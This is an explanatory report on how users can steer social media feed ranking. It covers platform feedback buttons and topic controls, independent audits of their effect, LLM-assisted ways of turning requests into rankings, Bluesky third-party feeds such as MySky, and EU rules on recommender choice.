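Facebook's buttons act more directly on the ranking formula than most input controls do. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced them as "Show more" and "Show less", and Meta has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the post's ranking score, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*. But the formula still scores every other post by the same criteria. Facebook also has to guess whether someone who presses "Not interested" on a quarrel about cyclists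 is tired of cycling, of that author or of quarrels.

A reset doesn't change the formula either. Instagram starts personalising again from what the user does after the reset, and the user still follows the same accounts unless they remove them. A reset would help the person whose friend turned out to be healthy, because it clears two weeks of misleading evidence. It would help less for someone who always lingers on alarming videos, because their new record would soon look like the old one.

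The time-ordered tab removes the ranking formula without replacing it with a better one. Someone who wants videos from strangers, ranked by something other than engagement, won't find them there. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) argues that requiring chronological feeds misses the main problem, which is how to design ranking that serves people's long-term interests.

### What Meta and TikTok now offer

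Instagram began testing a tool called Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, and soon opened it to all users in the United States. The tool lists the interests that Instagram has inferred for each user. Users can add or remove topics and watch sample videos for each (RTTNews, *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*). In 2026 Instagram extended the tool to its Explore page and then to the main feed.

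On 13 October 2026 Facebook added typed requests to its own version. The company says that it may ask people follow-up questions when they press "Interested" or "Not interested", and that recommendations "will update in real time" once they answer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). A large language model interprets what they write, and Meta combines the result with its existing signals. Meta gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). After that, the user's response to the new videos presumably decides whether the topic stays.

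Threads, Meta's text-based app, also has Your Algorithm, according to 24matins' *L'algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026). It has a more unusual control called Dear Algo, too. Users begin a public post with "Dear Algo" and ask for more or less of something, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, ForkLog reports. Meta's examples were asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet. Meta did not disclose how much a request counts or what happens when preferences conflict, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

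Dear Algo suits a match or a season finale. It is poorly suited to the illness videos, because the user would have to make the worry public and repeat the request every three days.

In TikTok's Manage Topics, users can ask for more or less of several broad subjects, each with its own slider. TikTok says the sliders don't remove a subject entirely. Its keyword filters, which block specific content, are a separate setting.

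### Testing the buttons

Most independent tests concern the older feedback buttons. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran one on YouTube from December 2021 to June 2022. In its *Quantitative study*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that gave most of them a "Stop recommending" button. Each person's button was randomly assigned to do one thing: send YouTube a dislike, send "Not interested", send "Don't recommend channel", remove the video from their history, or do nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model estimated the similarity of the rest.

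Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* tested four YouTube controls and called their overall effect "meager". The dislike button reduced unwanted recommendations by 12% and "Don't recommend channel" by 43%, according to Screen Rant. "Not interested" had the least effect of the four, 9to5Google reported. YouTube answered that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a fair objection, since Mozilla counted any similar video as a failure, even after a single click. But users who press "Not interested" have no way of knowing how little YouTube intends it to do.

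Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got much better results from the same buttons. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using a single method. They also surveyed American adults about the buttons and adjusted the answers to match YouTube's users by age and gender.

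| Method | Change in the topic's share of the homepage | Adults who knew of the button | Users' rating of it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | −77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | +32% | – | – |

Each homepage figure is an average over four topics, with only five accounts per topic, so small differences between methods mean little. "Not interested" was clearly effective, though. It cut criticism of religion from 42% of the homepage to 2%. No method significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video while it was being watched.

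Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Among Mozilla's volunteers, those who rejected any videos rejected about five on average, while the automated accounts had 40 tries. The volunteers also kept watching YouTube, perhaps including videos like those they had rejected. And Mozilla counted recommendations beside videos, where Liu and colleagues found no effect. It is harder to explain why "Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. Perhaps blocking a channel works the first time, while "Not interested" has to be used repeatedly.

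### What TikTok does when someone changes their mind

A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), tested what happens when people stop rejecting a topic. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues found a way to copy a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could make identical accounts behave differently and compare the results. This avoids much of the chance variation that affects other audits.

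In the first phase, accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in the For You feed. Betting made up 44.5% of the feed for the accounts that watched it and 1.5% for accounts that skipped everything. In the second phase, copies of the accounts either skipped the topic or marked each video on it "Not interested". A preliminary test with cooking compared both with accounts that kept watching:

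| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts that pressed "Not interested" had watched each cooking video first, so TikTok must have given the button more weight than the viewing. Pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 full runs and about equally well in the other five.

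In the third phase, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account then received significantly more of these videos than a matching account that kept rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". The button therefore seems to offer more lasting protection, although it had also left fewer videos on the topic in the feed, so those accounts may have had fewer chances to relapse.

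The accounts in this audit were more single-minded than people are, because they had no other interests and rejected every video on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint the people who press it.

Both audits counted videos on the unwanted topic, but neither measured whether the feed got better. If videos of motorway crashes had replaced all the right-wing political videos in an account's feed, the result would have counted as a complete success.

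The newer controls have been studied much less. No independent test of Your Algorithm or Dear Algo appears to have been published yet, and Moy writes that "there is little understanding" of how such tools alter feeds. The copying method would suit them well, since a researcher could make two identical accounts, type a request into one and compare their feeds for a month.

### How many people use the controls?

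Many people don't know that the controls exist. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of respondents had never heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button. Nearly all of them knew the dislike button, which worked less well. On TikTok, "Not interested" is in the Share menu or appears when someone presses and holds the video. Moy found that controls vary widely between apps, so a teenager who learns to use one on TikTok may not find it on Snapchat.

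Only 27% of Mozilla's volunteers rejected a video, even though they had installed an extension for the purpose. About a sixth of them, however, had no button for doing so. Social Media Today predicts that hardly anyone will use Instagram's topic list, because people really want convenience. It suspects that Meta is counting on this, since recommendations now drive the growth in time spent on Meta's apps.

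Low use of the controls may result as much from where companies put them as from a lack of interest. In the YouTube survey, 83% of the people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. Many people also chose X's time-ordered feed, which is a tab at the top of the screen, and most participants in the screen-time experiment set limits after a survey guided them through the process.

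The default feed would probably still influence what people see more than their settings would, most of the time. It needs no effort and collects evidence from every video someone watches, whereas a setting works only if a person finds it, understands it and remembers to update it.

### When a request and later behaviour conflict

Suppose the worried user tells the app to stop recommending illness videos, then lingers on one a few days later. The filter may have missed it, or a friend may have posted it. The app now has a clear instruction and more recent behaviour that seems to contradict it.

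If the software treats the instruction as a rule, the lingering has no effect, because the software removes illness videos before it scores anything, until the user lifts the rule. X removes posts that contain muted words in the same way. If the software treats the instruction as one more signal, it uses both the instruction and the lingering to calculate the score.

In the first feed example, the app scored an illness explainer at 3 expected minutes of viewing and a crash clip at 2.5. Suppose the request subtracts 2.4 from the explainer's score, and this penalty halves every week. Suppose also that lingering once on an illness video raises the explainer's expected viewing from 3 minutes to 3.6. All these figures are invented.

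| Weeks since the request | Penalty | Explainer's score, no lingering | Explainer's score, after lingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The explainer returns to the top once its score passes 2.5. That takes three weeks if the user never looks at another illness video, and two weeks if they linger on one. The app doesn't tell them in either case that the request has worn off. The relapses on TikTok suggest that its button works in roughly the same way, sending a strong signal that later viewing can outweigh. However, those accounts had watched every video they came across on the topic.

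Platforms have good reasons to treat some requests as signals rather than strict rules. People press buttons by accident, forget old settings and change their minds. Topics also have unclear boundaries, so a rule against illness videos might hide a report that the local hospital is closing, and the user would never know they had missed it. The rule might also fail to catch many illness videos. Kaplan and colleagues had an older language model sort TikTok videos by their descriptions and hashtags, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that people recognised. A newer model that could process the videos themselves would do better, but any rule still depends on how accurately the videos are labelled.

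Still, lingering on a video is weak evidence that someone wants its topic back, since the video may only have frightened them. Boeker and Urman (2022) add in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* that users can take back a like or unfollow an account, but they can't "unwatch" a video. Bringing a topic back too early is also worse than keeping it out for too long, because the user sees exactly what they asked not to see. If the topic stays out too long, the user can restore it in seconds, provided the app lists the exclusion somewhere.

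Trattner proposes separating three requests that today's controls often combine: seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month, and excluding it until further notice. A "show less" request could keep adapting to behaviour, while a pause would last its full term even if the user read a related article. Neither would stop people from finding the topic through search or seeing it from accounts they follow. The proposal seems right, and it would cost companies little. If someone watched several videos on an excluded topic, the app could ask whether they wanted it back, much as Facebook already asks follow-up questions about its buttons.

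### Do controls help users or burden them?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues for controls because, he says, following accounts "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape a feed. He thinks this explains part of people's unease about social media, a sense that "the experience is happening to them rather than being shaped by them". Some research suggests that control makes people more content. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* cites a 2021 study in which explanations and controls together increased people's trust in a feed and their feelings of competence and autonomy.

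A setting that does nothing can still make users feel in control. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues studied such placebo effects in *The Illusion of Control* in 2018. A company that judges a new control by asking users how they feel about it could easily mistake a placebo for a control that works. Social Media Today says that tools like Your Algorithm act "more like an assurance element than a practical tool". That reassurance may not last once people use the controls. In a Mozilla survey of 2,757 participants, many said that using YouTube's controls had changed nothing.

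Critics also object that controls shift responsibility to users. Once an app has a slider for illness videos, the company can blame anyone who still sees too many for not moving it. Common Dreams' *The Privacy Debate Reveals How Big Tech's "Transparency and User Control" Arguments Fall Flat* (2021) argues that user control wouldn't protect people even on feeds, partly because several systems determine what they see. In the YouTube audit, for example, a topic that had been cleared from an account's homepage could still appear beside the videos played on that account.

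In 2023 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, described a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked more than 100 times to see fewer distressing medical posts but kept seeing them. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that people who suffer from their feeds may already have used the settings.

Even if only a few people use a control, it can improve the default feed for everyone, because companies learn from their choices. Meta found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind, which likes alone would not have shown. It trained a model on such answers to predict what other people would say. X uses its "not interested" button in much the same way. These predictions improve the default feed only if the company gives them enough weight.

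## Can users set the goal of the ranking themselves?

Most controls inside the apps don't change the ranking formula. Users who want it to reward something else could write down what they want and have software add it to the score, or replace the platform's ranker with another. Researchers have tested written instructions mostly in small studies. Replacing the ranker already works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply its feeds, but the largest platforms don't allow it.

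### Turning a request into a score

A large language model can read a request such as "funny posts that aren't mean" and judge whether a post fits it. But a platform choosing among a million posts would need a million judgements every time someone typed a request. *CTRL-Rec*, the research design that adds a term *w* × *v* to the platform's usual score, avoids this by having language models make their judgements in advance. The researchers built a version for films:

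1. One language model wrote requests that film fans might make, based on people in MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. There were ten kinds of request, from one-off wishes to lasting preferences.
2. A second language model scored how well various films suited each request, which gave the researchers 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers used these examples to train two models that produce embeddings. One turns the user and their request into a vector *f*, and the other turns a film into a vector *g*. Training adjusts the models until the dot product *f* · *g* is close to the language model's score.
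4. The software computes *g* for every film in advance. When a user types a request, it computes *f* once and uses *f* · *g* as its estimate *v* for each film.
5. It combines *v* with a ranking based on the user's past ratings.

When someone types a request, only the request needs a new embedding, because the films already have theirs. If each vector had 128 numbers, comparing the request with a million films would take 128 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

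Platforms find candidate posts with the same two-tower method, so a request can also affect which items the system retrieves. Many other tools can only reorder what the platform has already picked, so they can't produce a calm feed if every candidate is about illness or motorway crashes.

The researchers first tested how far requests could change a feed. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second user's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap, and adding typed requests cut what remained by about 30% for pairs with similar feeds and by up to 45% for pairs with very different ones. However, the requests were written by a language model that could see the target feed, while a real user may have only a rough idea of the feed they want.

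The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using filters alone and eight minutes using both filters and typed requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Found it easy to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with the recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
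| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films they had already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films they marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that requests didn't reduce engagement, but the study was too small to detect a drop of one or two per cent, which would matter to a large platform.

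The results also depend on *w*, which the researchers set to 0.995. They describe the combination as an interpolation, so the ranking probably depended almost entirely on the request and hardly at all on the person's past ratings. That makes sense for someone choosing a film for the evening, but a social media company that judges changes by time spent might choose a much smaller *w*.

### Helping people say what they want

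People who type a request for a feed often leave out things that matter to them. They ask for funny posts, for example, without saying how much sarcasm they can stand. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the "articulation gap" and try to close it with an interview (*Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 2026). A chatbot asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what makes a post good or bad. The user also rates how important each answer is.

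One participant first asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the feed description rated short factual updates with a link to a reputable source highest. It rated posts lower for capital letters, alarmist phrasing, or foreign news with no clear relevance to the United States.

Popowski and colleagues tested the method on 400 people, who each began by describing a feed without help. About half then did the interview. The others wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider, which covered much the same topics as the interview. A language model used each description to build a feed from up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and everyone compared their own two feeds. Among those who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred their first one and 23% had no preference. The group without the interview split almost evenly, so neither a second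 attempt nor a reminder of what to consider explains the gain.

Pilot (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is a modified version of the Bluesky app that lets people correct a feed while they read it. Users can click on an author or a word in a post, then filter it out or give it a weight. A weight of +2 for "baking" would move posts with that word up the feed without removing anything else. In a later version, users can also type a request. A language model then suggests rules, the user decides which to accept, and a fixed formula applies them.

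Seven people tried the first version. They tended to use filters when they were certain about something and weights when it was a matter of degree. The main problem was that keywords didn't always capture what they meant. One person wanted less politics but couldn't find words that covered it, so they lowered the weights of particular authors instead.

Ten people then compared three versions of Pilot, from simple buttons on each post to a full set of rules, weights and explanations. With the buttons, people could reject a post but couldn't say why. One person rejected a post because they didn't trust its source, and seven found that the system had inferred the wrong reason for their reaction to a post. Several people found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. Participants cared most about seeing that a change had worked and being able to fix it if it hadn't. Quick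 reactions left behind old rules that people later had to clean up, which Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt".

With a ready-made list of values, people don't have to write anything. The tool that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested lets people set weights for values such as caring and tradition. Alexandria, a similar tool that *CTRL-Rec* describes, includes "cheerful" and "knowledge". But values are broad, so if the worried user raises the weight for caring to see posts about volunteering, they might also get posts about nursing a sick relative, which they may not want. Both tools are also limited to reordering posts that the platform has already selected.

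The choice between these methods is partly a trade-off between how easily users can check the ranking and how much they can express. A Pilot user can trace a post's position to particular rules, but those rules are fairly crude. The interview produces a description that can cover tone and purpose, but a language model judges every post against it, and the user can't easily check those judgements. When the ranking is based on values, users can see the weights but not why the model judged a post cheerful.

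### Feeds that anyone can run

On Facebook or X, one company stores the posts, ranks them and runs the app. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, a set of public technical rules that lets different organisations do these jobs. A custom feed is a program on someone's own server that reads Bluesky's public stream of posts. When a user opens the feed, the app requests a list of posts from the program and displays them in the order the program returns. Switching feeds doesn't change the user's account or who they follow.

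Popowski and colleagues report that people can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds. One of the most popular is called For You and is unrelated to X's feed of the same name. According to Willison, its developer, who goes by spacecowboy, runs it from a gaming PC in their living room, and about 72,000 people use it. The feed finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows other posts those people recently liked. The formula is simple enough that users can enter a post's address and see which of their own likes led to it.

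For You gives people a different ranker, but it still infers what they want from their behaviour. Even people who write their own ranker can have this problem. In *A Bluesky feed for one*, Wiggins (2026) describes a feed he trained on his own past likes. He soon noticed that likes are often social gestures, so a like for a friend's post may reflect the friendship more than an interest in the subject.

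Programming skills are becoming less necessary for building a custom feed. Bluesky has introduced Attie, an app that builds a feed from typed instructions, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can also test rankers on a live network without the platform's help. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment in which 2,000 Bluesky users received a feed ordered either by time or by one of two rankers the researchers designed. One ranker reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts, which engagement-based ranking tends to amplify, without evaluating the content of posts.

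### Moving a slider on MySky

MySky, the Bluesky feed with adjustable sliders, lets people directly control part of the ranking formula. By its own count, it had more than 60,000 daily users in late August 2026 (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). DiResta and Kramer gave the same figure in September.

The settings follow the order in which the system works. Users first decide where posts come from. In the example that DiResta and Kramer show, the shares are:

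- 30% from accounts the user follows
- 20% from posts that those accounts liked
- 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before
- 25% from posts that are popular across Bluesky.

Raising one share lowers the others. Another setting limits how old posts can be, from a few hours to a week.

MySky then gives each post two scores. One estimates how likely the user is to respond to it, for instance by liking or replying. The other measures how "constructive" the post is. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), this score rewards reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and penalises scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. An angry post can still count as constructive. The scoring builds on software from Google's Jigsaw, which also supplied tools for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

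Both sliders start at 0.5. To see what happens when someone moves one, suppose MySky multiplies each score by its slider's value and adds the results. The posts and scores in this example are invented.

| Post | Engaging | Constructive | Both sliders at 0.5 | "Engaging" raised to 0.8 | "Constructive" raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry opinion about cyclists | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | **0.82** | 0.65 |
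| Cyclist explains why they ride in mid-lane | 0.5 | 0.7 | **0.60** | 0.75 | **0.95** |
| Friend's new kitchen | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

At the starting settings, the cyclist's explanation comes first. If the user raises "engaging" above 0.625, the angry opinion overtakes it. If the user raises "constructive" to 1 instead, the angry opinion drops to last place. The posts, the predictions and the information about the user's interests stay the same. Only the reward changes, which makes this objective control.

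A third slider changes how much politics appears. MySky then applies penalties for repeated authors and topics. If an author's second post lost 0.2 points (again an invented figure), another explanation by that cyclist would fall from, say, 0.58 to 0.38 and rank below the kitchen post. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how scores and penalties affected its position.

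Users can decide how much constructiveness counts, but they can't yet redefine it. Someone who thinks moral outrage is the right response to an injustice may disagree with the score. MySky plans to add a language model that scores posts against a description the user writes, which would let people supply their own definition. Evidence that ranking by constructiveness makes people less hostile is still limited. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, sorting posts only by qualities like constructiveness had no significant effect on polarisation, and Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for this approach as "emergent".

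MySky's team also still decides which changes to keep. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, writes that MySky has to be something people "actually *want* to use", so even a research project has a reason to watch its user numbers. But the code is public and Stray encourages others to copy it, so anyone who disagrees with the team can run the system with a different goal.

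### The case for third-party rankers

In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed opening the big platforms to rankers like these. They called these rankers middleware because they would sit between a platform and its users. Their main concern was the political power a few companies hold by deciding which political speech billions of people see. Even if the companies use this power responsibly now, a later owner might not. They thought giving this power to a government would be no safer. Breaking up the companies might not work for long, because people join the network their friends use and one company could soon dominate again. They therefore wanted to keep the networks intact and let other organisations compete to rank what people see on them.

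Third-party rankers could also give users choices that settings inside an app can't. The organisation behind a ranker chooses the predictions, the formula and the product metric. A newspaper, a church or a trade union could offer a feed and judge it by asking members whether their time was well spent. Dissatisfied members could switch to another feed without losing their friends, so the organisation would have a reason to take their answers seriously.

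But people would need to know what they were choosing, and they can't learn much from a name like "For You". Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, suggest that outsiders audit the rankers and that users compare the rankers' results side by side. They also propose a daily vote on temporary priorities for the feed, such as more local news. A vote changes the feed for everyone, so it could help where personal settings can't, as with the students who wish TikTok didn't exist.

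### What stands in the way

A ranker needs access to posts and to some record of what people do with them. Bluesky provides both, but most large platforms don't, and X has been blocking the remaining ways to get them. In September 2026 Masnick, a technology writer who sits on Bluesky's board, reported that X had shut off Nitter and Xcancel, two services that let people read posts outside X. Browser extensions can reorder a feed without the platform's permission, but only on a computer and only with posts the platform has already sent.

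Privacy is a harder problem on networks where people post only to their friends. If you install an outside ranker on Facebook, it has to read your friends' posts to rank them, and your friends never agreed to that. Facebook once gave outside apps broad access to information about users' friends, which is how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of people. Running the ranker on the user's own phone would reduce the risk, because friends' posts wouldn't have to leave the device, but the phone would have to do the computation. Bluesky mostly avoids the problem because all posts there are public, as Suder (2024) warns new users in *A complete guide to Bluesky*. Suder expects Bluesky to add some form of private posts eventually, and custom feeds would then raise the same privacy problem.

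Computing costs depend on the method. For You needs only a gaming PC because it just compares likes. Collecting, analysing and indexing every post for a system like MySky costs thousands of dollars a month, according to AT Protocol. At $6,000 a month, that would be only 10 cents for each of 60,000 daily users. It is a lot for a new project with 50 users, so MySky offers developers access to its own system. Doing the same for Facebook's posts would cost far more, and having a language model judge each post for each user would cost even more. Methods like *CTRL-Rec* could reduce that last cost considerably.

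Even a cheap ranker needs funding. Graze, a company that provides tools for building Bluesky feeds, lets people who run feeds earn money from advertising. One of them says this income has let them donate more than $500 to developers, so the sums can be small. Third-party rankers that depended on advertising would have the same reason as the platforms to hold people's attention. Cheng and colleagues list alternatives, including subscriptions, donations, public funding and ownership by members. Platforms also have a financial reason to object, because they pay to store and deliver the posts and would lose advertising income if another company's feed led people to spend less time on the platform.

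Relatively few people may want to choose a ranker. Graze counts 13 million users across its 6,500 feeds, but doesn't say how often they use them. MySky and For You each attract tens of thousands of people on a network where every user could switch for free. Some people don't notice the option. One participant in the Pilot study had never tried Bluesky's customisation options because they felt "more invisible to me". People also want to stop adjusting the feed and read. Several participants valued being able to put Pilot's controls away, and one pointed out that they often use social media to relax. Most people would probably keep whatever feed the app opened with, so a platform could allow outside rankers and still decide what nearly everyone sees.

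Companies have also used legal threats against outside tools. In 2021 Facebook banned the British developer Louis Barclay and threatened to sue him over Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that emptied people's feeds by unfollowing all their friends and pages. Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked an American court in 2024 to confirm that he could release a similar tool. The judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet, so a developer would have to build one before finding out whether it was legal.

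Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in March 2025 with a start date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users transfer their data, including their connections to other people, and share it with other services through open protocols. This could help someone leave Instagram for a rival without losing touch with friends, and the rival might offer a choice of rankers. But the law doesn't require Instagram to show a feed ranked by someone else.

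### Would feeds that people choose be more one-sided?

If people can choose their own ranking, they may choose one that favours opinions they already hold. In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference made feeds more one-sided. The YouTube experiment with bots suggests that a platform's ranker sometimes shows people more moderate content than they would pick for themselves.

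However, a more one-sided feed doesn't necessarily make people more extreme. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues made Facebook feeds less one-sided and detected no change in attitudes. This is only indirect evidence about making them more one-sided, but it suggests that moderate changes in the mix don't have large effects on attitudes within a few months.

People also ask for things other than agreement, like the participant who wanted unbiased news and the one who wanted less politics of any kind. A Letterboxd user deliberately kept her request vague, saying "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". These people knew researchers were watching, and choosing films is very different from choosing political posts. Still, users can write a request for opposing views or set a weight for them, while a system that learns only from likes may never detect that they want any.

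Design can reduce the risk without overriding users' choices. Milli and colleagues, for example, put the less hostile post first only when a person wanted two posts equally. MySky sets constructiveness to 0.5 by default and lets people lower it. Since many users will never move the slider, the default may matter more than the range.

None of this would stop someone from building a ranker that shows only one party's propaganda, and some people would use it. Fukuyama and his colleagues accepted this because they believed that people have a right to seek out extreme opinions, and that the greater danger is that one company can promote or bury a point of view for an entire country. Their argument is persuasive as long as no single third-party ranker becomes as dominant as the platforms are now.

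## What does the law let users demand?

The largest platforms don't have to allow outside rankers, so what users can change depends mostly on what the company offers and what the law requires. The law varies widely by place. For example, adults in Amsterdam have a right to a feed that doesn't use a profile of them, while those in New York do not.

### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

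Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all online platforms, except those run by small companies, to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also list any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear.

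Article 38 adds a duty for the very large platforms, the same ones that must give researchers data under Article 40. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. Because the duty covers each system separately, Instagram can't satisfy it for Reels by offering a time-ordered main feed.

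Neither article gives users a say over the ranking formula or the product metric, or requires a company to publish its weights. Trattner notes that neither creates a general right to a full reset. The profiled feed can remain the default, and Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform to offer several options.

Article 38 restricts the data a platform can use to rank one version of its feed, but not what the platform optimises that version for. In 2023, for example, TikTok said that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular where they lived and around the world. Suppose a platform stops profiling the user but ranks such a feed by the average time that all viewers spend on each video. If viewers spend an average of 2.5 minutes on the motorway crash and 1 minute on the school report, the crash comes first for everybody.

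### Making a choice last

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam over how hard it was to choose and keep a feed not based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram both had one, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta had hidden it behind a logo. The apps also returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section.

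The court ruled on 2 October, four weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election. It ordered Meta to keep a user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to reach in places where it wasn't, such as Reels. According to Fabbri (2026) in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that choosing a feed takes a deliberate act, so moving between sections can't count as a decision to undo it, and that making people choose repeatedly wears them down. The court therefore treated the automatic return as a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface design that manipulates users, according to the CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

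Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) doubled the limit to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta had already changed the apps for most Dutch users on 6 January.

The ruling is still provisional. On appeal Meta dropped its main objections, but it said it would contest the alleged breach in separate proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Meta argues that the European Commission and other EU-level regulators should handle such questions, but the Commission had issued no official interpretation of the rule on accessible choices when Fabbri wrote in July.

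People who choose the non-profiled feed may also lose features. For example, Bits of Freedom said that these users lost direct access to private messages. The appeal court didn't decide whether this was lawful, because the group had made no claim about it. The orders therefore protect users' choice of feed but don't stop Meta from making the non-profiled feed less convenient.

Regulators could read Article 27 more ambitiously. For a doctoral thesis, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), Fabbri built a short-video platform with sliders for topics and variety. Users could also set how many videos came from each of two algorithms. Fabbri offers the design as a first blueprint for a common standard. The design would give users some control over the method of selection, which the Dutch orders don't.

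### EU guidelines on minors

The EU asks more of platforms when their users are under 18. Article 28 of the act requires platforms to give these users a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this means (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines recommend that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. TikTok's "Not interested" button may fall short, given the relapses in the audit.

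The guidelines also advise platforms to prioritise what minors deliberately tell them over what the minors' behaviour suggests. Following this advice would change what the system optimises, because a company would have to adjust its formula or retrain its models so that a teenager's rating of the school report counted for more than the minutes they spent on the crash clip.

However, the guidelines are voluntary. The Commission uses them to assess whether a platform complies with Article 28, so a platform takes a risk by ignoring them, but a teenager can't demand that it follow them.

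On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would make some of these recommendations binding. Platforms could no longer use designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. These protections would apply to every user the company hadn't established to be an adult. Children would also have to be 15 to open their own account on a service with certain risky features. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, lists profiling-based recommender systems among these features and notes that every large platform currently has at least one of the listed features.

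The European Parliament has called for a more direct measure, a ban on "engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors", according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Such a ban would target the objective itself, but lawmakers would have to define engagement carefully. Likes are engagement, and pressing "Not interested" arguably is too, so a broad definition would forbid some of the signals that platforms should rely on under the guidelines.

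### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The law would also protect adults, but it gives users no rights yet. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the law would start to apply 12 months after it entered into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

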